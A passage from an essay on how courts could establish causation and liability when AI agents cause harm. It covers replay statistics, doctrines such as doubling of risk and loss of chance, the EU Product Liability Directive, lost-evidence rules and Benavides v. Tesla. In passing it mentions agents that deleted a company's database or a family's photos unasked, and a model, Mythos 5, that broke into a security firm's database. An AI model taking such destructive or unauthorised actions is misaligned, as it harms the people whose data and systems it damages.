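The Gumbel mechanism is therefore an assumption, not a finding about the incident. Ravfogel and colleagues justify it mainly by precedent, since researchers have long used similar models of human choice. The assumption would be firmer if the agent's own software had picked tokens this way and saved the random numbers it used, because the result for that one token would then be a fact about how the software worked. Even then, the guarantee can fail if the software considers only the most likely tokens, as many programs do.

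A harmful run also involves thousands of tokens. Once the alternative run has diverged, the saved numbers no longer match comparable choices, so over the whole run the method can produce any answer within the bounds. Shah leaves this problem for later work. An expert who uses the Gumbel method should report the bounds along with its answer. Otherwise a court may mistake the lowest figure consistent with the evidence for the only one.

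### How many replays does a claim need?

The calculations so far treat *p* and *q* as exact, but an investigator has to estimate them from a limited number of replays. Suppose the agent does no harm in any of five replays with a correction. By the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate, the true rate of harm could still be about 43 per cent. When there is no harm in *n* replays, the upper limit is

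*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

| Replays, all without harm | Highest rate of harm within the interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 400 | 1% |

Canale and Soulis run five continuations of each correction, which is enough to compare diagnosers across 62 failures but too few for a finding about any one failure. Even if all five replays of the original action end in harm and all five corrected ones don't, the intervals for *p* and *q* extend down to 57 per cent and up to 43 per cent, respectively. At those values, the lower bound on PN is only 0.23. This calculation is cautious, because both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong at once. With eight replays of each and equally clear results, the same calculation gives a lower bound just above one half.

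Mixed results require many more replays. The lower bound exceeds one half only when *p* is more than twice *q*, so the investigator has to show that *p* − 2*q* is above zero. With *n* replays of each condition, the standard error of that quantity is

√{[*p*(1 − *p*) + 4*q*(1 − *q*)]/*n*}.

If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.3, the quantity is 0.2 and its standard error is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of replays of each condition. A 95 per cent interval then has an even chance of excluding zero with about 100 replays of each condition, and an 80 per cent chance with about 200.

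It is debatable whether a court should insist on 95 per cent confidence. Legal and scientific error rates measure different things, although *Too Many Probabilities* (Barnes, 2001) describes an apparent contrast in which the law seems willing to accept a 49 per cent chance of error and science only 5 per cent. The scientist's 5 per cent limits how often chance alone would produce an apparent effect, while the court's 49 per cent is the chance that this defendant did not cause this harm. Even if an investigator is almost certain that a reminder lowers the rate of harm from 100 to 90 per cent, the probability that the missing reminder made the difference in a particular incident is only 10 per cent.

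An investigator should therefore report the sampling error separately from the bounds. More replays reduce the sampling error but can't narrow the bounds beyond what *p* and *q* allow.

### How courts handle uncertain causation

Courts faced this problem long before AI agents, mainly in cases about drugs, asbestos and medical mistakes. Some have required proof that the defendant's conduct doubled the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who claimed that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the likelihood of such defects. The lower bound explains this rule because it equals 1 − *q*/*p*, which exceeds one half exactly when the risk more than doubles.

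The main objection is that failing to double the risk doesn't show that causation is unlikely. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives this warning, as do Dawid and Musio. Rates of 0.6 and 0.4 fail the test because the risk rises by only half, yet PN could be anything from 0.33 to 1. One can defend the rule by pointing to the plaintiff's burden of proof, but it then resolves the ambiguity in the defendant's favour without evidence that the defendant's version is right.

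Some philosophers object to relying on statistics alone, even when the risk has doubled. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* discusses a puzzle based on a 1945 Massachusetts case. An unidentified bus injures someone, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs most of the buses in town. Many people feel that this isn't enough to hold the company liable, although the bus was probably its own. Replays are better evidence than market share because they start from the recorded state of the run that did the harm. They still give only a frequency, so a court that rejects the bus evidence might want something more specific, such as the timeout in the log.

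Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, a court compensates the plaintiff for a reduced chance of a good outcome. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to investigate a patient's symptoms, and the patient died of stomach cancer. The jury put the chance of survival with proper care at 37.5 per cent. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the family would have lost under the ordinary rule. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed them 37.5 per cent of the full damages.

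For an agent incident, the lost chance would be *p* − *q*, the amount by which the carelessness raised the risk. Replays can measure this without any assumption about luck. The main objection is that defendants have to pay for harm they probably didn't cause. The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) Britain's House of Lords refused to adopt the doctrine even there. English courts do value lost chances in some claims for financial loss where the outcome depended on what a third party would have done, as in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). That approach might suit a case where an agent never asked a third party for approval.

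Under proportional liability, a defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the harm, or to its share of the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), a man had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure at two companies and while self-employed. Nobody could establish which exposure caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that each company was liable only for its share of the risk. The main objection is that victims aren't fully compensated when one of the wrongdoers can't pay, and Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma the same year.

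The table shows how much a company that lost $100,000 would recover under each rule, if a court were willing to apply it to an AI agent. Under proportional liability, the defendant's share of the loss is taken to be PN.

| Rule | Rates of 0.8 and 0.3 | Rates of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of risk | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Loss of chance | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Proportional liability | $62,500 to $87,500 | $33,333 to $100,000 |

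When an agent makes the same careless choice for many customers, the total its developer pays depends heavily on the liability rule. If the loss rate is 0.6 with the careless choice and 0.4 without it, 100 such choices lead to 60 losses instead of 40, a net increase of 20. Under the doubling rule, the developer pays for none of the losses. Under loss of chance, it pays a fifth of each of the 60 losses, equivalent to 12 full losses. Under proportional liability at the lower bound, it pays a third of each, equivalent to 20 full losses, which matches the net increase. This is a good argument for using the lower bound when incidents are frequent. It is a weaker argument for an individual customer, who gets a third of the loss whether the developer's carelessness caused all of it or none.

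## Who loses when the evidence is missing?

Every liability rule in that comparison requires values for *p* and *q*. In a lawsuit, the claimant has to measure them first, because the claimant bears the burden of proof. The claimant must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favour, or the judge ends the case. They must then show that each part of the claim is more likely than not to be true, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

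Most of the evidence about an AI agent's choice is on computers the injured person doesn't control. The company that runs the agent stores the log. The model's developer controls the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody can replay the decision without them. A customer may be able to copy the chat, but an outsider has less. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered could search its own records for traces of the intrusion, but those records wouldn't show what the model had read before it attacked. With no log and no model, nobody can measure replay rates, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1.

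A developer that blames the customer's carelessness normally has to prove it, so losing a log can hurt the developer too, but only once the claimant has made out a case. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the consultation before the European Union reformed its product liability law considered the burden of proof an obstacle.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The release of a better product doesn't by itself prove that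 an earlier one was defective, so a claimant couldn't prove a defect in Mythos 5 just by showing that Mythos 5.1 behaves better.

Claimants don't have to work out whether the model or the software around it failed. The company that sells the agent is liable for a defective component it built in, and so is the component's maker. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid liability or reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a third party's mistake.

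Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position would therefore get nothing for its deleted database, and neither would someone whose agent merely paid out money wrongly. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, and that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money.

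Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure, according to legal commentary on Mondaq. The directive tries to correct this by requiring courts to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to protect trade secrets.

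The directive also sets out when courts must presume what the claimant can't prove. They must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, courts must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. They must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

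### When the log is gone

Suppose a family buys an agent that organises files, and in January 2027 it deletes their photo archive. They complain in April, but by then the developer has deleted the logs, which it keeps for only 30 days. Under the directive, the family can sue up to three years after they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, long after this evidence is gone.

| Ground for a presumption | How the missing log affects it |
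|---|---|
| The developer didn't disclose evidence | Probably unavailable, since a deleted log is no longer at the developer's disposal |
| The product broke a safety rule | Little help, because the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and aim at traceability, not at preventing deletions |
| An obvious malfunction | The best chance, unless the developer can plausibly suggest that someone asked for the deletion |
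| Excessive difficulty | The missing log helps to show the difficulty, but not that a defect was likely |

The directive doesn't require companies to preserve evidence before anyone sues. A court might treat deliberate destruction as a failure to disclose, but routine deletion is harder to treat that way. The family's expert could still run the agent on copies of a similar archive. If it often deleted photos nobody had asked it to delete, that would help show that a defect was likely, even though the test couldn't reproduce what happened in January.

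If the court does presume a defect, the missing log then hurts the developer. The developer may suspect that one of the children told the agent to clear some space, but it no longer has the record that would prove this.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all of them will be on time. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German readers that the new law covers apps, software and AI from that date and lets consumers claim for lost data. In Austria, the consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that five days before the deadline the government had not put a bill before parliament. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law, so an Austrian family would have to rely on the old law in the meantime,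 though courts must interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law. Under its main provision, a court would have presumed that the defendant's breach of a duty caused the AI's output, which is the link that replays try to measure. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

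A European company's coding agent might delete the company's database because the agent's developer carelessly left out a confirmation step. The company would have had to prove the carelessness and the deletion, but it wouldn't have needed replays showing how often the agent deletes the database with and without the step.

The proposal had serious limits. For systems that were not high-risk, such as this coding agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose and preserve evidence, which would have filled the gap in the photo case, but only for high-risk systems. Proving carelessness without the developer's documents would often have been as hard as proving causation.

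In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing back AI liability rules.

### Lost evidence in American courts

American claimants rely on discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. If a party disobeys a discovery order, a federal judge can impose costs on it, treat disputed facts as proven or even enter judgment against it.

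Federal Rule 37(e) deals with electronic records that a party should have kept for litigation but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the records can't be replaced and their loss hurts the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable (an adverse inference) only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to keep records starts when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable, so losing a log that expired on day 30, before anyone had complained, will usually bring no sanction. A victim should therefore write to the developer at once and ask it to keep both the log and the version of the model.

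State courts have their own rules. In New York Courts' *Norton, Tessa vs. Brodsky Organization et al* (2026), the judge explained that a court may presume that deliberately destroyed evidence was relevant. If the evidence was lost through negligence, the other side must show that it was relevant, which is hard to do without having seen the log. Judges also have to establish what happened before they punish anyone. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) reversed a judgment against Walmart after a trial judge gave the company about twelve hours to answer an accusation of destroying evidence and then ordered an adverse inference.

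Claimants can also ask jurors to infer negligence from the event itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The victim couldn't say who had mishandled it, but barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Traditionally, the defendant must also have controlled whatever caused the harm.

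An agent's mistake is a weaker basis for this inference, because even a carefully built agent sometimes makes mistakes, and control is often split between a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider. Judges also have to keep the inference from reversing the burden of proof. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a Florida case in which the jury was free to infer that a motorcyclist had been negligent unless he proved otherwise. The appeal court ordered a new trial.

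Product liability law allows a similar inference, from a malfunction to a defect. This inference may suit agents better because it doesn't require carelessness. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeal court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked beyond it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

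Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded to Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected and its software had planned. It then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Thadani and Siddiqui add in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him the data was corrupted.

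Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the snapshot. Tesla searched its servers using two identification codes, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that this could overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes found the key data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

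The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the defect as proven. She refused both in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data, and the plaintiffs had recovered the data in time for trial. She ordered Tesla to reimburse them for the cost of recovering it.

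Both sides then used a video made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through them. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn him.

The method used for Tempe helps to separate these claims. At 62 mph, the UN's first simulated driver would need about 270 feet to stop. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late for such a driver, although automatic braking could just have stopped the car if it had braked hard at once. But the plaintiffs also argued that other data would show the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet, which would have been enough for either. (All of this assumes that McGee took his foot off the accelerator, which he was pressing.)

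In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, losing track of the evidence may have cost Tesla more than the legal fees Bloom ordered.

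Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement limits the total award to $172 million, while the plaintiffs say it allows the full sum, Michigan Public (2025) reports. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led the business groups, lists the appeal as pending.

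Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* covers sanctions imposed in October 2025 in a case about a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. The judge found that Tesla had withheld test records and stripped the file names from more than 123,000 pages. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, reports that another judge later recommended an adverse inference but let Tesla keep its defence. Electrek's later article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly attributes the sanctions to the trial judge in the $243M case, which was a separate lawsuit before a different judge.

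The Benavides family recovered the snapshot because the wrecked car held a second copy. Someone harmed by a hosted AI agent often has no such copy. Part of the record of the run may survive on the customer's computer, but the full input and the model may exist only on the companies' servers.

### Who can run the replays?

Even a claimant who obtains the whole log may not be able to use it, because replaying the decision requires the original model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later replays possible, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run the models. AISI could replay Mythos 5, which it didn't develop, because it had its own transcripts and access to the model.

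Four kinds of investigator could do the work, and the ones with the best access tend to be the least independent.

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including retired versions and internal activations | None | What it chooses |
| A contracted reviewer, such as METR | What the contract allows | Partial, since the developer grants the access | Depends on the contract |
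| A regulator with subpoena power | Can demand records and testimony, but may lack the skills to run replays | Strong | Often little until the case ends |
| A no-blame accident board | Can demand records, and works with the company's engineers | Strong | A full public report |

Companies investigating their own models can find and correct their mistakes. Anthropic found a fourth incident after disclosing three, and withdrew its explanation of the PyPI attack when later experiments contradicted it. But readers can't tell which experiments a company decided not to run or publish. A reviewer such as METR can check a company's reading of its transcripts, though it would also need access to the model to test a different explanation.

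A regulator can force a company to answer, but it has to know what to ask for. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million. An accident board such as the NTSB has the best record of explaining failures in public. It lets manufacturers' engineers take part but keeps their lawyers out, and it doesn't assign legal blame. It is also slow. The Tempe report took 20 months, and a hosted model might be gone by then unless the board secured it at the start. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, so it wouldn't take the case of a deleted database.

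In a lawsuit, a practical compromise would be for the claimant's expert to design the replays and the developer to run them on the original version of the agent. A neutral reviewer would confirm that the developer used that version and would receive every result, whichever side it favoured. The developer would keep its weights secret but couldn't select the experiments that suited it.

### Could the law require less proof?

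A legal duty to keep logs would help most with claims that fail for lack of evidence. Srinivasan proposes one version, which would require logs at each handover between agents. The duty would work better if courts presumed that a missing log would have supported the claimant. Otherwise, a company with a poor safety record could prefer a small fine to keeping a damaging log. This presumption would be harsh on a small company that accidentally lost its logs in a server failure. Complete logs also carry the privacy risks described earlier, and they leave open whether the harm would have happened without the agent's choice.

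Strict liability, in its strongest form, would make a developer pay whenever its agent causes harm, even if the product was not defective. This has the most appeal for outsiders, who never chose to use the agent. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, says the law has no clear answer for them. The victim would still have to prove that the agent did the damage, which is the easy part in a case like PocketOS.

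Business groups object that manufacturers would become insurers of everyone who uses their products. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, calls massive liability for obvious human error an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot could operate, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not industry custom in 2019, and that a company may add no safety features if it is punished for adding one without others.

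That is a reasonable worry about verdicts that depend on which features a product lacks. It applies less to full strict liability, because a developer that adds a confirmation step will pay for fewer deletions. Some developers might still withdraw useful agents altogether, especially small developers that couldn't afford insurance.

A no-fault scheme would go further and pay victims from a fund without a lawsuit. The American vaccine injury programme, funded by a tax on each dose, has a table of recognised injuries. If one appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A fund for agent incidents could similarly pay anyone who showed that an agent's command had deleted their data. The Product Liability Directive already allows governments to set up schemes to compensate victims who can't recover damages from anyone liable, preferably without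 using public money.

Such a fund would have to decide which harms to list, and people claiming for unlisted harms would still face the old problems of proof. It could also make developers and customers less careful, unless developers with worse records paid more into it and careless customers received less. If it replaced lawsuits, victims would lose the power to demand documents and would have less reason to look for evidence themselves. The Benavides family, for example, had the car's computer examined for their lawsuit, which is how they learned that Tesla had the snapshot.
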